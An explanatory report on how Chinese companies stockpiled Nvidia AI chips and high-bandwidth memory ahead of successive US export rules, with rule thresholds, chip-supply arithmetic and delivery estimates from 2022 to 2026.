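# How Chinese firms stockpiled Nvidia chips and high-bandwidth memory ahead of US export rules

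## What Chinese firms stockpiled and which US rules they were trying to beat

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted what American companies, and many foreign companies that rely on American technology, may sell to China's AI and semiconductor industries. The restrictions cover AI chips (processors built to train or run AI models), the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supplies them with data, and the tools used to make both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, tightened the restrictions several times up to 2025 and loosened one in 2026.

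Chinese firms saw most of these rule changes coming and built up buffers, meaning stock bought before a rule takes effect and still available after it. Internet companies that run AI models wanted finished Nvidia chips: the A800 and H800 in 2023, the H20 in early 2025, and the H200 and RTX Pro in 2026. Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, wanted parts to keep making them, above all memory. Factories such as SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, wanted chipmaking tools. A buffer of memory works quite differently from a buffer of finished chips because of what a chip contains.

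### What goes into an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device a customer plugs in. The finished device has one or more logic dies and several stacks of HBM, joined in a package.

The logic die does the computing. According to the research group Epoch AI, a single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has eight stacks and two logic dies, each roughly 665 square millimeters.

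HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory found in any computer. The manufacturer stacks DRAM dies and sells each stack as one unit. The stack sits beside the logic die on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of very short connections run between the two. Memory on an ordinary circuit board has far fewer connections and delivers data far more slowly. A customer can't buy a processor now and add the HBM later because the two have to be joined inside the package.

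A logic die without fast memory spends most of its time waiting for data. A language model has to reread its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory to produce each new piece of text, and the arithmetic units can't start until the data arrive. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an extreme case in which the processor is idle 90 percent of the time. CSIS also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

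Chips can use slower memory instead of HBM only if they are designed for it, and they lose bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, probably uses something close to the low-power memory in phones. Epoch AI estimates that it has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, with half the bandwidth. Huawei intends it for the stage in which a model processes a prompt, because that stage requires more arithmetic per byte fetched. The 910C's logic die cannot use slower memory in place of HBM.

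Dies and memory stacks are therefore useful only in the right proportion. Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, so Huawei's output is limited by whichever runs out first. If a firm holds 1,000 dies and 3,000 stacks, for example, it has enough memory for 375 chips. Those chips use 750 dies, and the other 250 go unused until the firm gets more memory. Real output would be a little lower because some packages fail in assembly, wasting good dies and memory.

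Huawei depended on foreign suppliers for both the logic dies and the memory in its 910C chip. A teardown found dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The two South Korean companies and Micron of the United States dominate the world market for high-bandwidth memory.

### The rules, from 2022 to 2026

Most of these rules require exporters to get a license, but BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice makes the requirement a ban. BIS has had more difficulty defining which chips to restrict, and it has changed the definition with nearly every rule.

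In late August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia and its rival AMD notices limiting their exports, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. A general rule followed on October 7. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. The rule's restrictions on chipmaking tools took effect immediately, and its chip controls took effect on October 21.

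The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second on the A100 and the stronger H100, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) pointed out that total computing power and memory bandwidth were unchanged. It argued that the slower links barely mattered for the usual ways of splitting a training job across chips, and called the new chips "effectively just as capable".

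In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route by dropping the interconnect condition. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the 4,800 threshold for computing power, renamed total processing performance (TPP), and made reaching it enough for a chip to be controlled. It also controlled smaller chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters.

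The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 TPP threshold by using more, smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on a 400-square-millimeter die has only half the computing power needed to reach that threshold, but two together reach it. Each chip is still controlled because its density is 6.0. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older planar silicon.

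BIS set a milder tier below these thresholds. It covers data-center chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could ship these chips to China without a license if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

The government announced the rule on October 17, and Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered its A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. In the published text, BIS set an effective date of November 17 and rejected companies' requests for longer delays, partly because it expected Chinese buyers to use the time to stockpile.

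Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP is just under 2,400, and its density is low enough to keep it out of the milder tier too. But neither measure includes memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

Until December 2024, Chinese firms could also buy HBM by itself, and CSIS notes that they acquired "massive volumes" of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then controlled HBM for the first time, along with more kinds of chipmaking tools. The HBM control is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes per second a stack delivers divided by its area in square millimeters. For example, a 110-square-millimeter stack that delivers 410 gigabytes per second has a density of about 3.7.

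Export controls begin at a density of 2. Between 2 and 3.3, a license exception lets American and allied suppliers sell if they deal directly with the firm that designs the chip, ship directly to the packaging site, and the finished product is not itself a restricted AI chip. When an outside packaging site does the work, the supplier must also count the stacks that come back inside finished chips and report any unexplained gap of more than 1 percent. The rule sets 3.3 as the upper limit of this exception, though CSIS gives it as the point where control begins. The difference hardly matters for a buyer like Huawei. HBM2, which dates from 2016, remains available for uses other than AI chips, but the later generations HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E do not.

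The rule applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because they make their memory with American tools. It took effect on December 2, and suppliers had until December 31 to comply with the memory controls. It did not cover memory already packaged inside an AI chip that was legal to export, so the H20 stayed on sale.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. This time the government published no rule and set no numerical threshold, and the public learned of the requirement from Nvidia on April 15. By August the government had begun to grant some licenses.

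On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The policy became a rule on January 15, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license, but BIS now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and over six times that of the H20.

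The conditions limit volume as well as performance. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

### Two ways to work out how long a stock lasts

It is tempting to ask of every stockpile when it runs out. For memory and logic dies the question makes sense, because making a chip uses them up. The time until they are gone, here called cover, is:

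cover in months = usable stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly new supply)

If a firm has 12 units in its warehouse, uses 2 a month and still receives 1 a month from domestic makers or smugglers, its stock shrinks by 1 a month and lasts 12 months.

This calculation is least reliable where it subtracts new supply from use. If new supply stops, the same 12 units last 6 months. If it rises to 1.5 a month, they last 24. If it reaches 2, the stock never runs out and the formula gives no answer. An estimate of cover can therefore be badly wrong even when the size of the stock is well known, because nobody outside the firm knows how much is still coming in. A firm can also make its memory last longer by making fewer chips each month, but this doesn't increase the total number of chips the stock will yield, so that total deserves as much attention as the date the stock runs out.

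A memory stack is usable, and so adds to cover, only if a current chip design can take it. Epoch AI notes that the Samsung memory in Huawei's stockpile was largely HBM2E, which does not fit the newer Ascend 950DT. Huawei can use that memory to build more 910Cs, but not the 950DT, which it would presumably rather build.

Finished chips and chipmaking tools need a different calculation, because using them does not consume them. An H800 that a company installed in 2023 can still be running in 2026. What shrinks is the share of the company's needs that it meets. Some chips fail, tools wear out or stop for want of a spare part, and meanwhile the need itself grows. If a stock meets the whole need today, then:

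share of need met after *t* years = (fraction surviving each year)^*t* ÷ (yearly growth factor of need)^*t*

If a firm's computing needs triple every year, a cluster of chips that meets all of them today will meet a third of them after one year and a ninth (11.1 percent) after two, even if no chip fails. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year, the share after two years is 10.0 percent, so failures make little difference at this rate of growth.

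Such a stock meets a shrinking share of the firm's needs over time, so any estimate of how many months it "lasts" depends on a cutoff, stated or not. In the example with no failures, the cluster meets less than half of the firm's needs after about seven and a half months and less than a tenth after a little more than two years.

Unlike chips, tools produce new supply. A factory that bought extra machines before a rule took effect can make more dies every month for years, as long as it can keep the machines running. The spare parts it bought with them get used up, so the first formula applies to those parts.

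Each 910C that Huawei makes uses eight stacks of its stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and adds one working AI chip to China's stock. Huawei can make chips from the stockpile only until it runs out, but the finished chips will keep working. Their value from then on will depend on how fast the need for computing grows.

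## The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

The first restrictions gave Chinese companies almost no time to stock up, because the US government imposed them on Nvidia by letter in August 2022 without publishing a rule in advance. TechPowerUp, citing the Chinese outlet Jitwei, reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, still received A100s, along with H800s, at its mainland data centers in 2023. TechPowerUp presumed the company had ordered the A100s before the ban.

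Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the H800 in early 2023. By then, China's internet companies were rushing to train their own language models. A Baidu employee told the Financial Times that the company couldn't train any such model without these chips, Data Center Dynamics reported.

Buyers soon also had reason to fear losing their supplier. By June 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, was publicly warning that restrictions on AI chip sales to China would cause American industry to permanently lose business. Chinese firms therefore had at least three and a half months of warning before the rule of October 17. It is hard to tell from the figures how many chips firms ordered out of this fear and how many they needed for their models, because either motive could lead to the same order.

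### What the four companies ordered

On August 9, 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s worth $1 billion for delivery that year. According to the Reuters summary published by Malay Mail, the four companies had also bought $4 billion worth of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024.

The many outlets that repeated these numbers all relied on one newspaper story, which cited unnamed sources. The story attributed the 2023 figure to "multiple people familiar with the matter." *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) attributes the larger 2024 figure to two people close to Nvidia. None of the four companies confirmed it.

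The 2023 figures imply a price of $10,000 per A800. The 2024 figures for ByteDance imply the same price, since Data Center Dynamics put its share at almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million. ByteDance had about 10,000 Nvidia processors at the time, so this order would have multiplied its stock by eight.

It is harder to estimate how many chips the remaining $3.3 billion for 2024 would buy, because the story didn't say which ones the companies had chosen. At $10,000 each, the whole $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s. If the companies wanted H800s, at an assumed $25,000 each, it would buy 160,000.

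TechPowerUp reported that ByteDance alone placed $1 billion of orders with Nvidia in 2023, which doesn't fit well with the Financial Times figure of $1 billion for all four companies' deliveries that year. Perhaps the newspaper's sources were counting only the A800s still to be delivered. The Jitwei figure is third-hand, though, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the orders. According to The Sun (Malaysia), it replied that internet companies and cloud providers spend billions of dollars a year on data-center equipment and often order many months ahead. A Chinese model developer told Qian that these processors would stay scarce for another year or two, and a buyer facing such a shortage would order early whatever the US government did.

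But Qian also gave a reason related to US policy. Experts told the paper that Chinese companies were rushing to order because new export controls generally don't affect confirmed orders. If so, a company could protect itself by signing a contract, and the delivery date mattered little. That would help explain why four-fifths of the money was for chips due the following year.

The experts were wrong about the rule that came in October. An export control applies when goods leave the country, so a buyer who signs an order in August for delivery in March gets nothing if the rule takes effect in between. The $4 billion in orders would add to Chinese firms' stockpiles only if Nvidia could ship the chips before the rule took effect.

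### The cutoff in October

The October 17 rule let Nvidia keep shipping A800s and H800s for about 30 days, until November 17. Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong elsewhere.

Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the 30 days ended in mid-November. If that is right, the first $1 billion of the orders reported in August did arrive.

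The push lasted six days, until the government told Nvidia on Monday, October 23, that the rule applied immediately to its shipments of A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips. Nvidia gave no reason for the change in its filing, and the Commerce Department did not immediately explain it, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The order did not name the L40 or the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia had listed both among the products the rule covered, but they were minor items for companies training large models.

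Judging by Nvidia's sales, China was taking roughly $32 million to $40 million of data-center products a day in the quarter to October 2023 (the next part of this section explains the calculation). The order took away the last 25 of the 30 days, so at that pace it stopped about $0.8 billion to $1 billion of goods. It could have stopped more only if Nvidia had had more to ship, and Nvidia was short of chips for all its customers. Even with the full 30 days, Nvidia would probably have left most of the 2024 orders unfilled.

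Nvidia cannot have delivered many of the chips in the six days it did have. Kress said in November that China and the other affected countries had consistently brought in about 20 to 25 percent of data-center revenue over the past few quarters. If their share for the quarter to October would otherwise have been 20 percent, and early deliveries raised it to 25 percent, those deliveries would have been worth about $0.7 billion. Much larger deliveries would have pushed the share outside the range Kress gave.

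By the end of October, according to the Wall Street Journal report, the 2024 orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had grown to more than $5 billion, and Nvidia might have to cancel them. The $5 billion total reported in August had included $1 billion for delivery in 2023 and only $4 billion for 2024. Either the companies had ordered at least another $1 billion since then, or the two newspapers' sources were counting different things.

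Nvidia told Lim that it was allocating its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. It also applied for licenses for some Chinese customers, but stated in its annual report, published in early 2024, that it had received none for the restricted products. So China legally received no chips from the 2024 orders for A800s and H800s, except any shipped in those six days.

In October, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect from the new rules, which was a little too optimistic. A month later, Kress said that the forecast for the next quarter would have been higher without them (Fortune, 2023). Customers elsewhere bought much of what China no longer could, though apparently not all of it.

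### How many chips arrived

Nvidia has never published how many A800s and H800s it sold, but it publishes its data-center revenue every quarter and gave China's approximate share of it. Multiplying the revenue by that share and dividing by the price of a chip gives an estimate of the number sold.

Nvidia's third fiscal quarter ended on October 29, 2023, six days after the cutoff, so nearly all the A800s and H800s it legally shipped to China that fiscal year fall in the first three quarters. The revenue figures below come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* and, for the quarter to July, from its results announcement. The first-quarter figure is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

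| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | China's share | Implied sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 20–25% | $0.9–1.1 billion |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | 20–25% | $2.1–2.6 billion |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 20–25% | $2.9–3.6 billion |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | about 5% | about $0.9 billion |

The first three quarters add up to between $5.8 billion and $7.3 billion. There is reason to prefer the lower figure, because the share Kress gave in November was not for China alone. In August, she had put China's share at 20 to 25 percent, including networking equipment, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. In November, the same percentages covered "China and other affected destinations", including Vietnam and parts of the Middle East, but only for products that now needed a license, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3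 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

This can be checked against Nvidia's annual report, which put China at 14 percent of data-center revenue for the whole year, or $6.7 billion of $47.5 billion (Nvidia 2024). Subtracting about $0.9 billion for the last quarter leaves $5.7 billion for the first three, just under 20 percent of data-center revenue in those quarters. Because the published percentages are rounded, the share could be between 18 and 21 percent. The rest of the estimate uses $5.7 billion.

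Some of that money did not buy AI chips, because data-center revenue also includes the cables, switches and adapters that join chips into clusters. Kress said in November that networking revenue had passed $10 billion a year, which is about $2.5 billion of the quarter's $14.5 billion in data-center revenue. If Chinese buyers spent the same 17 percent on networking as everyone else, they spent $4.7 billion on chips.

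The price is the weakest part of the calculation. The reported orders price an A800 at $10,000. TechPowerUp gave an average of around $10,000 for the H800 too, which is hard to believe because the H800 has the full computing power of the H100, three times that of the A800, and buyers were competing for it. A more sensible assumption is $25,000, close to what H100s were selling for in 2023. The count depends on the average price across both chips.

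| Average price per chip | Chips bought with $4.7 billion |
|---|---|
| $10,000 (all A800s) | 470,000 |
| $15,000 | 320,000 |
| $20,000 | 240,000 |
| $25,000 (all H800s) | 190,000 |

The companies probably bought a mix of the two chips. If they split their money evenly, they got about 240,000 A800s and 95,000 H800s, or about 330,000 in total. If they spent 75% of it on H800s, they got about 120,000 A800s and 140,000 H800s, or 260,000 in total. The second split may be closer for the later months. Kress said that the vast majority of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October came from the H100's generation, and China made half of its spending over the three quarters in that quarter.

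The uncertainty shrinks if the chips are counted in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a number of H100s. On the measure that the US rules use, the A800 has about 0.32 of an H100's computing power and the H800 matches the H100. The all-A800 case is therefore 150,000 H100-equivalents and the all-H800 case is 190,000, with the two mixed cases in between. A dollar bought roughly the same amount of computing power either way, so the total depends less on which chip the companies chose. It still depends on the price they paid, and at $35,000 per H800 the all-H800 case falls to about 135,000.

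Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of about 24,000 A100s. The chips that reached China in those nine months had the computing power of around twenty such clusters. They were spread over many companies, though, so no company could have used them all on one model.

Several things could push the estimate up or down:

- Nvidia sold Chinese customers other data-center chips too, such as the L4 and, from the autumn, the L40S. Every dollar spent on those lowers the count of A800s and H800s.
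- Some customers bought complete systems, with ordinary processors and other parts included. Their cost per AI chip was higher, which also lowers the count.
- The A800 had been on sale for about three months before the first quarter in the table began. If China took a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in that time and spent all of its chip money on A800s, that adds about 60,000 chips.
- Smuggled chips, which appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to some other country, are missing entirely.

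Billing addresses are a more serious problem, because they can overstate or understate Chinese purchases. Nvidia sorts its revenue by where it sends the bill, and warns that the final customer may be somewhere else. China and Hong Kong accounted for $10.3 billion on that basis in the year to January 2024, for all products, including gaming cards. If the 14 percent data-center share uses the same basis, it makes up about two-thirds of that total. A Chinese server maker might have resold some of those chips to a customer abroad. A Chinese internet company might also have bought servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the chips in them would then count as Taiwanese sales.

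Few independent counts are available to check this estimate. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2023, five weeks before the October rule, that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of H800s and A800s. That is consistent with the estimate, but would also be consistent with one twice as large. They also predicted that China would have more than a million Nvidia chips at least as good as the A100 by the end of 2024. Reaching that total would have required close to the largest plausible number of arrivals in 2023 and most of China's 2024 orders, or else a great many A100s from before the ban. The forecast reflects what buyers and analysts expected, but it is poor evidence of how many chips the 2023 buying delivered.

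Counts for single companies are even rarer. Bloomberg (2023) reported that a Morningstar analyst wrote in September 2023, after a meeting with the video company Kuaishou, that the company had stockpiled 10,000 A800s. At the price in the reported orders, the chips would have cost about $100 million.

In the August story, the four largest buyers had reportedly ordered $1 billion of chips for 2023, but these accounts suggest that $4.7 billion worth had reached China by late October. Smaller buyers such as Kuaishou could not easily account for the difference, so the $1 billion must have left out a lot, probably chips that the four had already received and the H800s they had ordered separately. The story's $5 billion total therefore understated what China received in 2023, and four-fifths of it was for chips that mostly never arrived.

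Chinese companies' orders showed real panic, but the deliveries are hard to distinguish from the general rush for AI chips. China's data-center purchases from Nvidia more than doubled, from about $2.9 billion in the year to January 2023 to $6.7 billion in the next, even though the second year included a quarter with almost no sales of the best chips. But Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue more than tripled in the same period, and China's share stayed close to its earlier level up to the cutoff. If Chinese companies were trying to buy far ahead of their needs, Nvidia wasn't sending them enough chips to do it.

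After the cutoff, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter to January 2024, and Kress expected a similar share in the next quarter (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*). At its earlier share, China would have bought at least $3.7 billion of equipment that quarter, but it bought about $0.9 billion, none of it A800s or H800s. A little of the fall may have been by choice, since Lim also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies were less interested in Nvidia's weakened products because cheaper Chinese chips came close to them.

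### How long the chips lasted

Tencent was the first of the four to say how well supplied it was. On a call with analysts on November 15, 2023, its president, Martin Lau, said that Tencent had been the first company to order H800s and now had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. He said it had enough chips to keep developing Hunyuan, its language model, for "at least a couple more generations" (Deng, *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*).

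Lau gave no number of chips and no date. Model generations are also an odd measure of a stockpile, because the chips can be reused for the next model once a training run ends. If that model needs more computing, it takes longer to train on the same chips.

If a company with 10,000 chips trains its current model in 30 days, and each new model needs three times the computing of the last, the next run will take 90 days and the one after that 270. A company unwilling to wait more than 100 days therefore has enough chips for one more generation. If its engineers can halve the computing each new model would otherwise need, each model needs only 1.5 times as much as the last. The runs then take 45, 68 and 101 days, and the same chips are enough for two more generations. How many generations a stockpile can train depends as much on the company's patience and its engineers' skill as on the number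 of chips.

In May 2025, eighteen months after his original statement, Lau told analysts that Tencent still had enough high-end chips to train its models for a few more generations, and that good results no longer required ever larger clusters. If Tencent had only been using up its stock, it would have had fewer generations left by then. Tencent had also bought H20s in the meantime, so the remark doesn't show how long the H800s alone would have lasted, but it does show that the original statement should not be read as a countdown to Tencent running out of chips.

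In November 2023 Tencent was already taking steps to make its stock of chips last longer. Bloomberg reported that the company would keep its best chips for training and use the others for inference, the everyday running of finished models. Tencent was also looking for Chinese suppliers of training chips. Lau admitted that the ban did affect Tencent's ability to rent out AI chips through its cloud service.

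In November 2025 Tencent's managers said that it had enough chips for its own use but still too few to rent out, which was slowing the growth of its cloud business. A company can decide how large a model to train and schedule its own work around the chips it has, but it has much less control over how much computing its cloud customers want, and they can go elsewhere.

Alibaba, which runs a much larger cloud business than Tencent, sounded far less confident. On November 16, 2023, the day after Lau's call, it abandoned its plan to spin off its cloud division and gave the new US export controls as the reason. This was compatible with Lau's remarks, because he was confident about Tencent's own models but worried about its cloud business, and Alibaba's announcement was entirely about cloud. The announcement is weak evidence that Alibaba was short of chips for its own models, since Alibaba didn't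 say how many chips it held and companies drop planned listings for more than one reason.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, told Bloomberg in November 2023 that 01.AI, his eight-month-old startup, had bought enough Nvidia chips to last about 18 months, as Nunwick (2023) reported in *Signal*. The company had started buying earlier that year, partly with money borrowed from Lee's venture firm, because "we felt we had to", according to ABC 17 News' *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*.

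The same article says Huawei stockpiled a two-year supply of chips before US restrictions hit it in 2020. Huawei built those chips into the phones and network equipment it sold, so its stock shrank with every sale, whereas 01.AI would still have nearly all of its chips after 18 months.

What Lee must have meant is that for 18 months the chips would be enough for what 01.AI planned to do. 3DTested's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* read him the same way, and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how large its planned models were. With chip failures left out, the earlier formula for the share of need met can be turned around to give the time until a company outgrows its stock:

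months until the need exceeds the stock = 12 × ln(stock ÷ present need) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of need)

If 01.AI's need for chips tripled every year, an 18-month supply would have required owning about 5.2 times as many chips as it was using when Lee spoke. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue slightly more than tripled in the same year, but the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. The same stock would have lasted about 29 months if the need doubled each year, and less than nine months if it grew tenfold each year.

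The claimed supply also didn't shrink over time, as a real one would. In January 2024, two months after Lee first gave the figure, DIGITIMES still described 01.AI's reserve as enough for the next 18 months, though the reporter may only have been repeating the old number. The same article said Lee was looking at how to use Chinese chips in the company's work, which would require rewriting some of its software.

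Lee's 18-month supply would have run out in May 2025, but 01.AI's plans changed before then. In early 2025 it stopped trying to train the largest models and turned to smaller ones and to products for businesses. This work needed fewer chips, so its existing stock would last longer. Other firms kept using the chips they had bought in 2023 for demanding work. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on H800s at the end of 2024, more than a year after the last legal shipment.

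## Buying high-bandwidth memory before December 2024

The October 2023 rule kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), one of the scarcest parts inside those chips. According to CSIS, the 2022 and 2023 rules focused on logic chips and chipmaking tools, and their few limits on memory, which applied only to particular buyers and uses, had little effect.

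The gap mattered less in 2022 than it did later. Nvidia's chips come with their memory already inside, so a ban on the chips also blocks that memory. HBM sold separately is useful mainly to companies that have their own logic dies, and the controls on chipmaking tools were supposed to keep Chinese designers from getting many good dies.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls while SMIC was still struggling to make them in volume, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). At the 910C's ratio of four stacks of high-bandwidth memory per die, Huawei needed about 11.6 million stacks just to use the dies from TSMC.

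Other Chinese companies that design AI chips, including Baidu and a number of start-ups, also needed HBM. They couldn't get it in quantity at home because Huawei and CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, were still working on HBM2, the generation before HBM2E. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM in December 2024, one reason it gave was that China's own AI chips relied on imported memory, so cutting off the memory would slow their production.

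### The buying of early 2024

*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024), a Reuters article published on August 6, 2024, cited three unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung because they expected the United States to restrict it. The companies had been buying more since early that year. One source said that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

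Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which Huawei was using in its Ascend chips. HBM3E, the newest generation at the time, was two generations ahead and scarce everywhere. The buyers also included Tencent, satellite manufacturers and Haawking, a chip-design start-up, so not all of the memory was going into AI chips.

Huawei's share may have been larger than such a list suggests. US rules from 2020 already limited what foreign chipmakers using American tools could sell to Huawei. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold HBM to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

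Reuters gave no total and said the volume and value of the stockpiled memory were hard to estimate. The 30 percent figure comes from one person and is a share of a revenue number that Samsung doesn't publish. But the story appeared before anyone could know how the rule would turn out, and its account of who was buying and why fits what came later.

Chinese buyers had months of warning. A week before the August story, Reuters had reported that the US government planned to announce the new restrictions that month, including limits on HBM. The announcement slipped to December, which gave buyers about four more months. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts the whole warning period at nine months. On November 27, five days before the announcement, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the rule could come the following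 week and would probably affect Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

### Why Samsung had memory to sell

Two of those three suppliers had little HBM available for China. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, according to Yang and colleagues. SK Hynix, a major supplier to Nvidia, concentrated on newer generations and said in 2024 that it had sold all of its output for that year and nearly all for 2025.

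Samsung was in a weaker position because it had trouble getting its newest memory into Nvidia's chips. In January 2025, The Korea Times' *Samsung earnings sink amid slow transition to AI chips* (2025) still attributed Samsung's lag behind SK Hynix to setbacks in supplying HBM to Nvidia. Samsung therefore had production capacity that its American customers weren't using, and Chinese companies wanted an older product it already knew how to make.

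Samsung had planned to move away from that older product quickly. In January 2024, it expected advanced HBM to make up half of its HBM sales volume in the first half of the year and 90 percent in the second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record"* (2024). If "advanced" meant HBM3 and newer, HBM2E and older types would, under that plan, have fallen to about a tenth of the volume by the time the US rule arrived.

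### Whether the rule covered HBM2E

Chinese companies had reason to hurry only if the rule was going to stop them from buying HBM2E, and the text of the rule shows that it was. Patel and colleagues are wrong to describe the rule as covering "anything more advanced than HBM2E", which would have left HBM2E itself on sale.

The rule doesn't name any generation of HBM, so whether it covers HBM2E depends on that memory's bandwidth density. The rule controls memory with a density above 2. A license exception is available for densities below 3.3, but it doesn't apply to restricted AI chips.

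The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* calculated HBM2E's density from the fastest version's bandwidth of 461 gigabytes per second and an estimated area of 100 to 125 square millimeters. The result, 3.7 to 4.6 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, is well above the control line and also above the upper limit of the exception. The table applies the same areas to the standard speeds of the other generations.

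| Generation | Gigabytes per second per stack | Density | Under the December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 2.5–3.1 | Controlled, but the exception is possible |
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.7–4.6 | Controlled, no exception |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.6–8.2 | Controlled, no exception |
| HBM3E | about 1,200 | 9.6–12 | Controlled, no exception |

The result for HBM2E doesn't depend much on the exact area. A stack delivering 461 gigabytes per second would have to be larger than 230 square millimeters, about twice its real size, to fall outside the control. Slower HBM2E delivers about 410 gigabytes per second. On the largest assumed area, its density is just under 3.3, so in principle a supplier might have used the exception for some customers, but not for a chip like the 910C. The Bureau of Industry and Security also states in the rule that every HBM stack then in production had a density above 2.

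An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), correctly treated HBM2E as banned when it described how some was still reaching China. The firm's later description was probably a slip, and "HBM2E and anything more advanced" would have been close to correct. So HBM2E, the memory that Chinese companies were buying in bulk, was about to become illegal to sell to them.

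### The estimate of 13 million stacks

The grace period for HBM ran its full length, from December 2 to December 31, 2024, whereas the one for Nvidia's chips in 2023 ended after six days.

The best-known estimate of Chinese companies' purchases comes from SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. They estimated that other suppliers and ways of shipping brought the total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

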